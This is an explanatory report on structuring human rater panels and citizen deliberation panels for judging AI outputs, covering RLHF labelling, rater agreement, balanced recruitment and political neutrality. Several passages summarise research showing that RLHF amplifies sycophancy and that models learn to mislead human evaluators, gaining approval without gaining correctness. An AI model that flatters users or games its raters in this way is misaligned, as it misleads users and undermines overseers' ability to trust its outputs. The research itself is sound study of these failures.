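# Structuring panels of human raters for evaluating AI outputs: balance, discussion and disagreement

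## What rater panels do and how their judgements are used

Companies and research groups that build large language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. Raters judge one item at a time, usually a pair of responses to the same prompt. A rater panel is the set of raters whose judgements on the same items are combined or compared. Developers use these judgements to train models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to score existing models.

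The raters on a panel usually never meet. The panel behind one large public dataset had more than 6,400 members in 77 countries and regions, who each followed written instructions and judged independently.

### One item, from prompt to label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published that panel's instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The panel rated about 40,000 items for the chip maker NVIDIA. An item from another dataset, reprinted in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), can illustrate the process. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response 1 lists factors to consider, in 356 words. Response 2 replies in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

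Under NVIDIA's rules, raters first skip any item that contains personal data or requests unsafe content or medical, legal or financial advice, so some of the most contested material is never rated. The necklace item passes this check, and three to five raters then judge it independently. Each scores both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then picks one of six verdicts, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. A separate option covers cases where both responses are useless. Each rater also adds a sentence or two of justification. Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools.

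The instructions also rank the reasons, with helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should normally count only when everything else is equal. A rater who finds the two necklace answers equally good should lean slightly towards the shorter one, so the choice may reflect the instructions rather than the rater's taste.

Suppose five raters answer +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. NVIDIA's team keeps the three scores that are closest together (+2, +2 and +1), averages them to 1.67 and rounds to +2, so the label becomes "Response 2 is better". The label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred Response 1. If the three closest scores had spanned more than two points, the team would have dropped the item as too subjective or too carelessly judged.

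Developers check the raters as well as the ratings. For the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. Attention checks are also common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a person, excluded 151 of its 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behaviour.

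### From labels to a trained model

Training a language model takes far more judgements than a panel can supply, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as a prediction of how much people would like the response. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards, a and b, into a probability:

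P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the panel's labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training affects a bias among raters, using the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each response is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 60% of the time. The reward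 gap is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that endorsed the false belief in 20% of its answers before training would do so in 27% at β = 1 and in 65% at β = 5. These illustrative numbers assume that all agreeing responses earn one reward and all correcting responses another. But the general result, that training amplifies the behaviour, holds for any behaviour that tends to go with high reward, and Shapira and his co-authors found such reward gaps to be common in their experiments.

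A 60/40 lean would be easy to overlook in a table of ratings, but it matters much more once a developer optimises a model against those ratings.

Even a perfectly balanced panel would not guarantee a balanced model, because some faults arise after the panel has finished. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when training used every individual rating and not just the majority's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models preferred jargon and vague wording much more than people did.

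### Labels as a test score

Testers can also use human comparisons to evaluate models directly, without a reward model. They rank the models by counting wins or by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with one number per model. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three paid raters compared each pair of model-built user interfaces, and the majority decided which was better. For *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public put questions to two unnamed models with web search and voted for the better answer, casting about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. Only the person who asked the question judged each pair of answers, and that person knew what they wanted from it.

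Researchers also use human ratings to check automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), Son, Ko and colleagues had 15 people grade Korean-language answers and compared their grades with those of 20 models. A few projects study the spread of opinion instead of reducing the ratings to a single label. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 25 ratings for this purpose on each response to a set of open-ended prompts.

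### Why two raters differ

Some disagreement is random error. A rater may slip, be tired, or choose arbitrarily between two nearly equal responses, and might answer differently next week. Some disagreement arises because the item or the instruction is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are fair readings of the request. Other disagreement is a real difference of view, in which two careful raters read the item the same way but want different things from it.

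In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, which is unwanted variation, from signal, which is the differences that stem from people's beliefs and experience. They advise developers to keep the signal and reduce the noise through clear guidelines, practice rounds and small pilots.

Bias is a systematic lean in ratings that comes from who judges or how they are asked, rather than from the quality of the item. It doesn't always show up as disagreement, because if every rater favours long answers, the panel can agree and still be wrong. Bias can also come from how raters are managed. In NVIDIA's data, raters from one vendor tended to give firm verdicts, while raters from another tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in the vendors' training, though easier prompts might also explain it.

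A camp is the set of raters who share a position on the issue an item concerns. Polarisation occurs when camps move further apart. On NVIDIA's scale, two camps that averaged −1 and +1 before a discussion might average −2 and +2 after it. Group polarisation needs only one camp, and occurs when a like-minded group moves further in the direction it already leaned. For example, a panel whose members all sit near +1 might end near +2 after a discussion. If two camps hold separate discussions, group polarisation within each camp produces polarisation between them.

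### How often raters agree

Published figures for rater agreement on model outputs vary with the task, the number of options and the treatment of outliers. The table includes figures from three papers that used panels of three raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports. *SocialArena* (2026) covers the social intelligence of models, and *AttuneBench* (2026) covers emotional conversations. Kappa, a coefficient of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

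| Source | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Pairs of research reports | 3 experts | 71.4% between any two raters; kappa 0.43 |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | Pairs of user interfaces | 3 | Kappa 0.53 |
| *SocialArena* | Preferences, with four options | 3 | All three agree on 39%; no two agree on 8% |
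| *AttuneBench* | Preferences in emotional conversations | 3 | 57.6% between any two raters; kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref data | Pairs of chat responses | 4 | Kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 data | Chat responses scored 1 to 5 | 3–5 | Kappa 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of responses, including code and science | 3–5, three kept | Kappa 0.89 after filtering |
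| Son and colleagues | Korean answers scored 1 to 5 | 2 | 83.9% identical or one point apart |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Pairs of search-based answers | Experts against the user | 68%, ties excluded |

When two people choose between the same two responses, they agree between 57% and 71% of the time, compared with about 50% if they chose at random. Agreement also varies by subject, and the experts who compared research reports reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts.

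The 0.89 is well above the other figures, and the filtering explains much of the gap. Keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the items that still divide people produces high agreement whatever the raters think. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the developers removed raters they distrusted or who often differed from the others. Some of those raters were surely careless, but others may have held a minority view, and disagreement alone doesn't show which were which.

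Asking the same person to judge the same items twice is one way to estimate how much of the remaining disagreement is random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where their first preference was strong and 58.6% where it was not. With only ten people, this estimate is rough, but raters who contradict themselves on a third of items will contradict each other at least that often, even if they share the same outlook.

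That fits poorly with the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, who read samples of items that divided raters and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity and unclear prompts, with plain errors a minor cause. They inferred these causes from the text of the items and did not go back to the raters. A person who preferred the long answer about the necklace on Monday might prefer the short one on Thursday, and the item would still count as a disagreement about length. Probably many items do divide people over taste, and many raters' tastes are also not very firm.

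High agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers classifying violence on television pursued agreement so single-mindedly that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a police action series. Few of the items behind these figures concern questions that divide the public, so the figures are weak evidence of how a panel would split on, for example, a model's answer about abortion.

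### What an overall preference leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) is an early study of what preference scores measure. The researchers asked one group of online workers to mark specific errors in model outputs and a separate group to rate the same outputs for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less. The raters were paying attention, since they marked down responses that the researchers had deliberately taken from a different prompt more than 97% of the time. The researchers then had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone and carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. Compared with these annotations, the workers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive.

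Later work has mostly added reasons to doubt raters' judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check answers from models before and after training on human feedback or an imitation of it. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming tasks. The models were small, and the evaluators might have done better with more than the three minutes they had for a question and ten for a program, but paid raters also work under time pressure. In Search Arena, higher preference correlated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations as with citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

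In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where the guidelines stressed substance, only 5.9% of raters' written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything like flattery. But these justifications are weak evidence of what influenced the raters, since a rater won over by a confident tone will sincerely report that the answer was correct. Raters also don't always follow the guidelines. Under NVIDIA's instructions, length should rarely affect the verdict, yet about 31% of the justifications in the later HelpSteer3 data used words related to length.

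### Why raters work apart, and three proposals

Raters usually work separately because independent errors tend to cancel. If each rater independently picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three raters and 84% with five. If the others follow the first to speak, the figure stays at 70%. Agreement is also more informative when raters work separately, because raters who have conferred may agree out of politeness. Separate work is easier to schedule too, since raters spread over 77 countries can work at any hour, whereas a discussion requires them to be available at the same time.

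Having raters work independently does not correct a bias they share. If an assertive tone misleads raters so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right even less often, 35% of the time. A rater who misreads the prompt while working alone also has nobody to point out the mistake. Kraus and Kroll note that some labelling projects already let annotators discuss their disagreements and settle on one label, but they use discussion to resolve difficult items rather than to form judgements.

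Three changes to the usual design are meant to address these weaknesses. Together they make a rater panel more like a deliberative poll, which surveys citizens before and after briefing and discussion. The first is balanced materials, a briefing that sets out the main opposing cases in terms each camp accepts as fair, so that raters do not judge a contested answer knowing only one side. The second is group discussion, held between a first-round and a second-round judgement. The third is confidential judgement, a rating that other panel members cannot see or trace to the person who gave it.

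Raters who never meet have that confidentiality from one another by default. Once they talk, the panel has to be designed to preserve it, and discussion can also make their judgements less independent. The evidence has to show whether discussion corrects more errors and misreadings than it spreads, and whether a private vote afterwards is enough to protect a rater who remains unconvinced.

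## Choosing between a rater panel and a citizen deliberation panel

Before recruiting anyone, a developer has to decide what kind of question the panel will answer. A rater panel suits questions about the quality of particular outputs, such as which of two explanations of a tax form is clearer. Questions about the rules a model should follow, such as whether it should share an opinion on abortion when a user asks for one, often call for a citizen deliberation panel. This is a group drawn from the public, often by lottery, that learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views.

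A single rating can reflect both a rater's aims and her predictions about what will achieve them. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, a member of the public who compares a model's replies to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she picks the reply she thinks will help most. Almost everyone shares her aim, but she has no medical training and her prediction may be wrong. If another rater picks the other reply, their ratings don't show whether they disagree about aims or about medicine.

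A developer can separate the questions by asking whether more information or care would settle the matter. If a doctor could tell Alice which reply is safer, the developer needs better-qualified raters. If well-informed people would still disagree because they want different things from the model, someone has to set a rule, and more ratings won't determine who should set it.

### How a deliberative poll works

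The political scientist James Fishkin first described the deliberative poll in 1988, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run more than 150 of them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe its aim as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue, given the time and resources to consider it more deeply. A typical poll has five steps:

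1. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample and survey it on a list of specific proposals.
2. They send participants balanced materials, which outsiders have usually vetted.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups.
4. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.

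Organisers often give both surveys to a control group that doesn't take part, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of that month's news.

Many polls now take place by video. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* how Stanford's platform works without human moderators. The software places 5 to 12 people in each room. An agenda has three to six items, and the main arguments for and against stay on the screen while people talk. Participants join a visible queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. They move to the next item when a majority wants to or when time runs out, and at the end they vote on two questions to send to the experts.

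Participants in the poll don't have to reach agreement, because the result is their second set of survey answers and how far they differ from the first. A citizens' assembly is more demanding, since its members usually meet over several weekends, hear evidence and write recommendations together. A developer who already has two or three candidate rules can use a poll to learn which one informed people prefer. An assembly is more useful when the developer doesn't yet know what the options are.

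### How the two kinds of panel differ

| | Rater panel | Citizen deliberation panel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge the quality of outputs | Advise on the rules a model should follow |
| Selection | By skill, language and availability, sometimes with demographic quotas | By lottery or random sampling, to mirror a population |
| Mandate | Apply the developer's guidelines | Say what the public would want on reflection |
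| Unit of judgement | One response, or a pair | One proposal |
| Time per question | Minutes | From about a quarter of an hour to several hours |
| Information | Guidelines, sample items, sometimes web search | Balanced materials and answers from experts |
| Discussion | Usually none | Central to the process |
| Payment | Per task or per hour | Usually a flat stipend |
| Output | Labels, scores or rankings | Survey results before and after, or written recommendations |
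| Accountability | To the developer, through quality checks | To the public, through published materials and results |

These differences affect whom a panel can leave out and how it should pay its members. A developer can reasonably drop raters who fail a test of skill, and HelpSteer2 also dropped some whose ratings often differed from the others'. On a citizen panel, that would be like removing people from the electoral roll because of how they voted. Payment per task rewards speed, which does limited harm when raters are judging a short answer but would defeat the purpose of a discussion. A stipend pays people for attending, so it brings in some who couldn't otherwise afford to give up a weekend.

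Developers most often blur the difference in mandate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can supply evidence about some fact, such as what people find offensive. Or they can have some authority over how a system behaves, because they represent the wider population. According to the paper, projects seldom say which role they intend, although the choice affects how to write the instructions. NVIDIA's raters seem mostly to extend the designers' preferences, since the company told them in advance which reasons should count most.

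Suppose a developer recruits 300 raters who match the national population in age, sex, region and party, and 62% of their choices favour responses in which the model gives no political opinion of its own. This is useful evidence of what the public prefers, but it isn't a public decision, just as an opinion poll isn't an election even if its sample matches the electorate exactly. The raters judged one response at a time, under guidelines that may already have favoured neutrality, and perhaps without knowing that their choices would become a general rule. Nobody has to explain to the rest of the public how the result was used.

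A citizen deliberation panel has a better claim to legitimacy than a rater panel, because its members know they are considering a rule and have heard the objections to it. However, critics such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont regard a vote in which everyone can take part as more legitimate than a choice by a randomly selected few. A panel that a company convenes also depends on the company to act on its advice.

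### What each panel can cover

Suppose 300 raters each judge 40 items, spending five minutes on each. That gives 12,000 ratings, enough for 3,000 items with four raters per item, and takes 1,000 hours in total, or a little over three hours per person. Now suppose 300 citizens each spend eight hours over a weekend reading about six proposals, discussing them and questioning experts. That takes 2,400 hours in total, or 400 hours per proposal, compared with 20 minutes of combined rater time per item.

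Some real polls cover more than a handful of proposals. Hewitt and colleagues list 34, across six topics, on the agenda of a large poll on chatbots that Meta held in 2023.

With that agenda, 300 citizens would each answer 34 questions in the second round. That makes 10,200 answers, nearly as many as the raters' 12,000 ratings, which are spread over 3,000 items. The margin of error on each proposal would be about 6 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because people in the same room influence one another. Four ratings per item are far too few to estimate what the public thinks of it. But a citizen panel working at this pace could not label a training set.

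### Anthropic and OpenAI: public input without discussion

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model applies when it compares responses. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write one. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to vote on short statements and add their own on Polis, an online tool. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

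To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement scores 0.77 if 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, but 0.57 if 95% and 60% agree. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction.

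Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Separate raters, paid at least $15.50 an hour, found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. If so, a model can score lower on matching the public's opinions because it follows the public's rules.

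*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly prevents this. In the example with 95% and 60%, if the first group is twice the size of the second, the statement fails even though 83% of all participants agree with it. But the formula doesn't give the same protection to a minority spread evenly across both groups. If 12% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.77 and passes. The participants also voted alone, with a page of instructions but no balanced materials or discussion, so they had no chance to persuade one another.

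OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) worked in the opposite direction, from judgements of outputs to rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

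The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect what people generally like rather than what the Spec requires. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also acknowledges that participants judged each case without weighing principles against each other, for example considering erotica without considering children's safety.

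In effect, OpenAI used a rater panel to answer a question about rules. The panel gave the company many concrete cases and written reasons, which a vote on general statements doesn't provide. But OpenAI treated the participants' responses as evidence and kept authority over the rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such work more ambitiously, as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped.

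### The Stanford and industry forums

The forums that Stanford's lab has run with technology companies are much closer to the deliberative poll. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in four countries took part, and another 1,108 served as controls. Another forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user.

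In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) joined a single forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred that agents ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

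These are clear answers to questions about rules, and a developer could turn the one about approval directly into an instruction for raters. The companies' use of them is harder to establish. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings but no resulting product decisions. Hewitt and colleagues used four earlier deliberative polls as a standard for judging the influence of six language models. They compared how people's views on 65 proposals shifted after talking to the models with how views on the same proposals had shifted in the polls.

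Organizations other than companies can also sponsor deliberation panels. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in a Colorado law about automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The margin of error for 52 people is about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado figures can show only large differences.

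### Wikibench: a community that labels and discusses

Some questions are for a particular community to decide, rather than the public. Wikipedia uses AI tools to flag edits that may damage an article, and what counts as damage depends on Wikipedia's norms. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a system on which Wikipedia editors label edits themselves. Each editor gives an individual label and can mark it as low confidence. Editors then discuss the edit and settle on a shared label, which anyone can change and which doesn't have to follow the majority. The individual labels stay on record.

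Twelve editors, paid $150 each, used the system for a week and labelled 757 edits. Early on, two of them disagreed about an edit that added links to an article already full of them. One argued that too many links make a text hard to read, and the other that this doesn't really damage an article. The disagreement led the participants to discuss what "damaging" means, and it exposed a missing rule in the researchers' definition. The participants had the authority to rewrite the definition, and under their new one, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging.

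To check the labels, Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits that had different labels in Wikibench and in an older system with one labeller per edit. Five other editors discussed these edits afresh, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's. Wikibench's labels were also used to compare two AI tools. The newer tool's developers had found it better than the older one at predicting which edits people would undo, but the older tool did better when measured against Wikibench's labels (0.84 against 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

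The Wikibench study was small, and its participants were volunteers who already knew Wikipedia's customs for settling disputes. Paid raters who have never met have no such shared customs. Participants' names were also visible, and one participant worried that less experienced editors might follow the "big guys". Even so, Wikibench is good evidence that people who apply a rule find gaps in it that those who wrote it missed.

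### Citizens set the rules, raters apply them

In a hybrid design, citizens set the standard for responses and raters apply it, which is the work each panel does best. Citizens might decide, for example, that a model should set out the main positions on abortion without giving its own view. Raters then judge which of two responses does this better, which is a narrower question than which one they prefer. This should reduce the influence of their own views on abortion, although a rater may still find a response fairer when it favours their side.

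Konya and colleagues tested a version of this for conversations about mental health. About 300 members of the US public discussed what a model should achieve, and a language model drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support. Seven mental health experts refined the objectives, and another 300 or so members of the public voted on them. The researchers kept an objective only if it had the support of more than 75% of voters overall and more than 66% in every group they compared, such as each political party and religion. The experts then wrote rules for meeting the objectives, and a language model scored responses against the rules instead of human raters doing so.

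Public support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%. On 65 test responses, the automated scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' assessments. The method therefore seems workable, at least on a subject where people broadly want the same outcome. The near-unanimity is less impressive because the process discarded objectives that divided people. Konya and colleagues note that agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies, and that future work should deal with conflicting wishes. On abortion, the objectives left after discarding the divisive ones might be too general to help a rater choose between responses.

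A developer also needs to check that the instructions it gives raters match the rule the citizens agreed on. Huang and colleagues reworded the public's statements themselves, and OpenAI inferred its proposals from rankings. A developer could ask the citizens to vote on the final instructions, with a few worked examples, before raters use them. Wikibench suggests also keeping some of the citizens available afterwards to settle cases the rule doesn't cover.

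### Who chooses the questions

The main objection to all these projects is that developers still choose the questions. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The details above support the objection. OpenAI selected the prompts, and Anthropic's researchers and their partners wrote the 21 statements that started the vote and decided how many statements to keep after it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the 2025 forum as gathering feedback on questions that the industry is considering. Meta says its guiding questions are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions leave little room for people who would rather not have agents at all.

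Defenders can reply that a company knows which decisions it is about to make, and that a panel on any other subject would have little effect. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, argues for public deliberation more broadly in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* and reports that participants are open to many uses of chatbots as long as people are properly informed. Outsiders also vetted the forum's briefing. But one of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the companies, and even a careful check of the briefing can't add a question the sponsor left out.

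Polis offers a partial remedy because participants can add their own statements. Huang and colleagues doubt that their opening statements made much difference once there were 275 to vote on. A deliberative poll could likewise reserve part of its agenda for participants' proposals. The sponsor could also promise beforehand to reply publicly to every recommendation and give reasons for each one it rejects. Without that promise, a company can run a forum well and still ignore its recommendations.

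## Recruiting a balanced panel

The mix of people on a panel can decide which response wins. Suppose an item concerns gun control and the raters fall into two camps. Response A has the approval of 80% of the first camp and 40% of the second, while response B has the approval of 65% of each. If the first camp makes up 70% of the panel, A wins by 68% to 65%. On a balanced panel, where the camps carry equal weight, B wins by 65% to 60%. With the same approval rates in each camp, A overtakes B once the first camp makes up more than 62.5% of the panel.

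Training can magnify even a three-point lead for one camp of raters, as Shapira and colleagues showed with sycophancy. A developer can avoid an accidental majority by recruiting equal camps or by giving the smaller camp's ratings more weight. Both methods require knowing which camp each rater belongs to.

### How much demographics explain

Age, gender and ethnicity are the easiest characteristics to balance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a careful attempt at Google to recruit 120 US raters, ten for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The team recruited 123, who all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, so differences between groups can't come from differences in what they read.

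The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z and only 27 to Generation X or older. A developer who wants equal groups should plan to replace raters who fail quality checks. The dataset also sorts raters by gender, race and age but not by politics. About 14% of the conversations were on political topics, but researchers can't use the dataset to check whether liberals and conservatives judged them differently.

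Other studies have found real but mostly small demographic differences. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026), men rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments at 1.77 on average and women at 1.58, on a scale from 1 to 5. Age groups differed more than the sexes did. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in whether people labelled a tweet as sexist to the tweet itself, and the other 8% to demographics and random error. Even when demographics explain little of the overall variation, one group can differ greatly from another. In the same data, the odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

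Raters' politics had the strongest influence on labels in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), where people labelled social media posts about a US election. Even so, the associations were modest. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.27 between raters' ideology and their use of the label "speculation", and 0.17 for party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to apply the label, but conservatives tended to apply it less.

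Many datasets don't allow this kind of check. *Who and What?* (2026) uses four datasets of rated text. All four include the raters' gender and age, but only two include their politics.

The Community Alignment dataset is a much larger attempt at demographic balance. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons of model responses from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They separately surveyed nationally representative samples from the same countries, 15,000 people in total. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two of the four usually reflected opposite values, such as religious and secular ways of comforting someone after a loss. In all five countries, preferences clustered around the middle but spread widely, so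 a panel that matches a country's demographics will still include people with sharply different values.

Recruiting more raters from a group, such as religious people, won't show what they want if none of the responses appeals to them. In the same research, 21 models answered the prompts in English, and their responses leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four responses generated in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

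### Party or position on the issue

Even a panel balanced by party can be lopsided on a particular issue. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approve of labour unions. A panel with equal numbers from each party would split 70 to 30 in favour of unions, the same imbalance as in the gun control example.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided this problem by sorting people by their position on each issue. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 contested US issues, from abortion to universal basic income. For each issue they chose a "canonical question", a survey question that captures the main line of disagreement. For gun control, they searched an archive of opinion polls and found that pollsters had asked 39 times between 1993 and 2024 whether it was more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. In their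 own version, they asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and they assigned each person to one of two camps based on the answer.

The wording of a canonical question needs care because it determines who counts as an opponent. The question on student debt asks about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but its answer options mention no limit. Some people would support cancelling $10,000 and oppose cancelling debt without a limit.

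The researchers found that participants' positions often did not fit the left-right axis. Each participant took a position on four randomly chosen issues, and most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main axes along which answers varied. The left-right axis was the strongest, but a second axis accounted for almost as much of the variation. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to the second axis than to the first.

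The mixed answers are weaker evidence against using party than they may seem. If everyone took their own side's position 80% of the time on each issue, only about 41% would do so on all four. Liberal positions on the 20 issues also tended to go together. Party is probably a fair stand-in for position on many issues, but a poor one on unions or the death penalty.

A rater can belong to the larger camp on guns and the smaller camp on the death penalty, so a developer who sorts raters by issue needs a different panel or different weights for each issue. The timing of the question about raters' positions may matter too. PARETO's participants stated their position just before they read a response on the same issue, which could have prompted them to judge it as partisans. Google's raters gave their demographic details after finishing their work. A developer could ask about positions in a recruitment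 survey some days before the rating begins.

### Maximum equal approval

In July 2025, a US executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sought to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality" (Brookings, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). Later that year, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias.

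Stray (2025) had already proposed a measure of neutrality in February, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. When a model answers a controversial question, the same percentage of people on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments.

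PARETO puts the idea into a formula. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two camps' approval of response y to prompt x. The Pareto frontier, P(x), is the set of responses for which no alternative would please one camp more without pleasing the other less. The neutral response y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the camps:

y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

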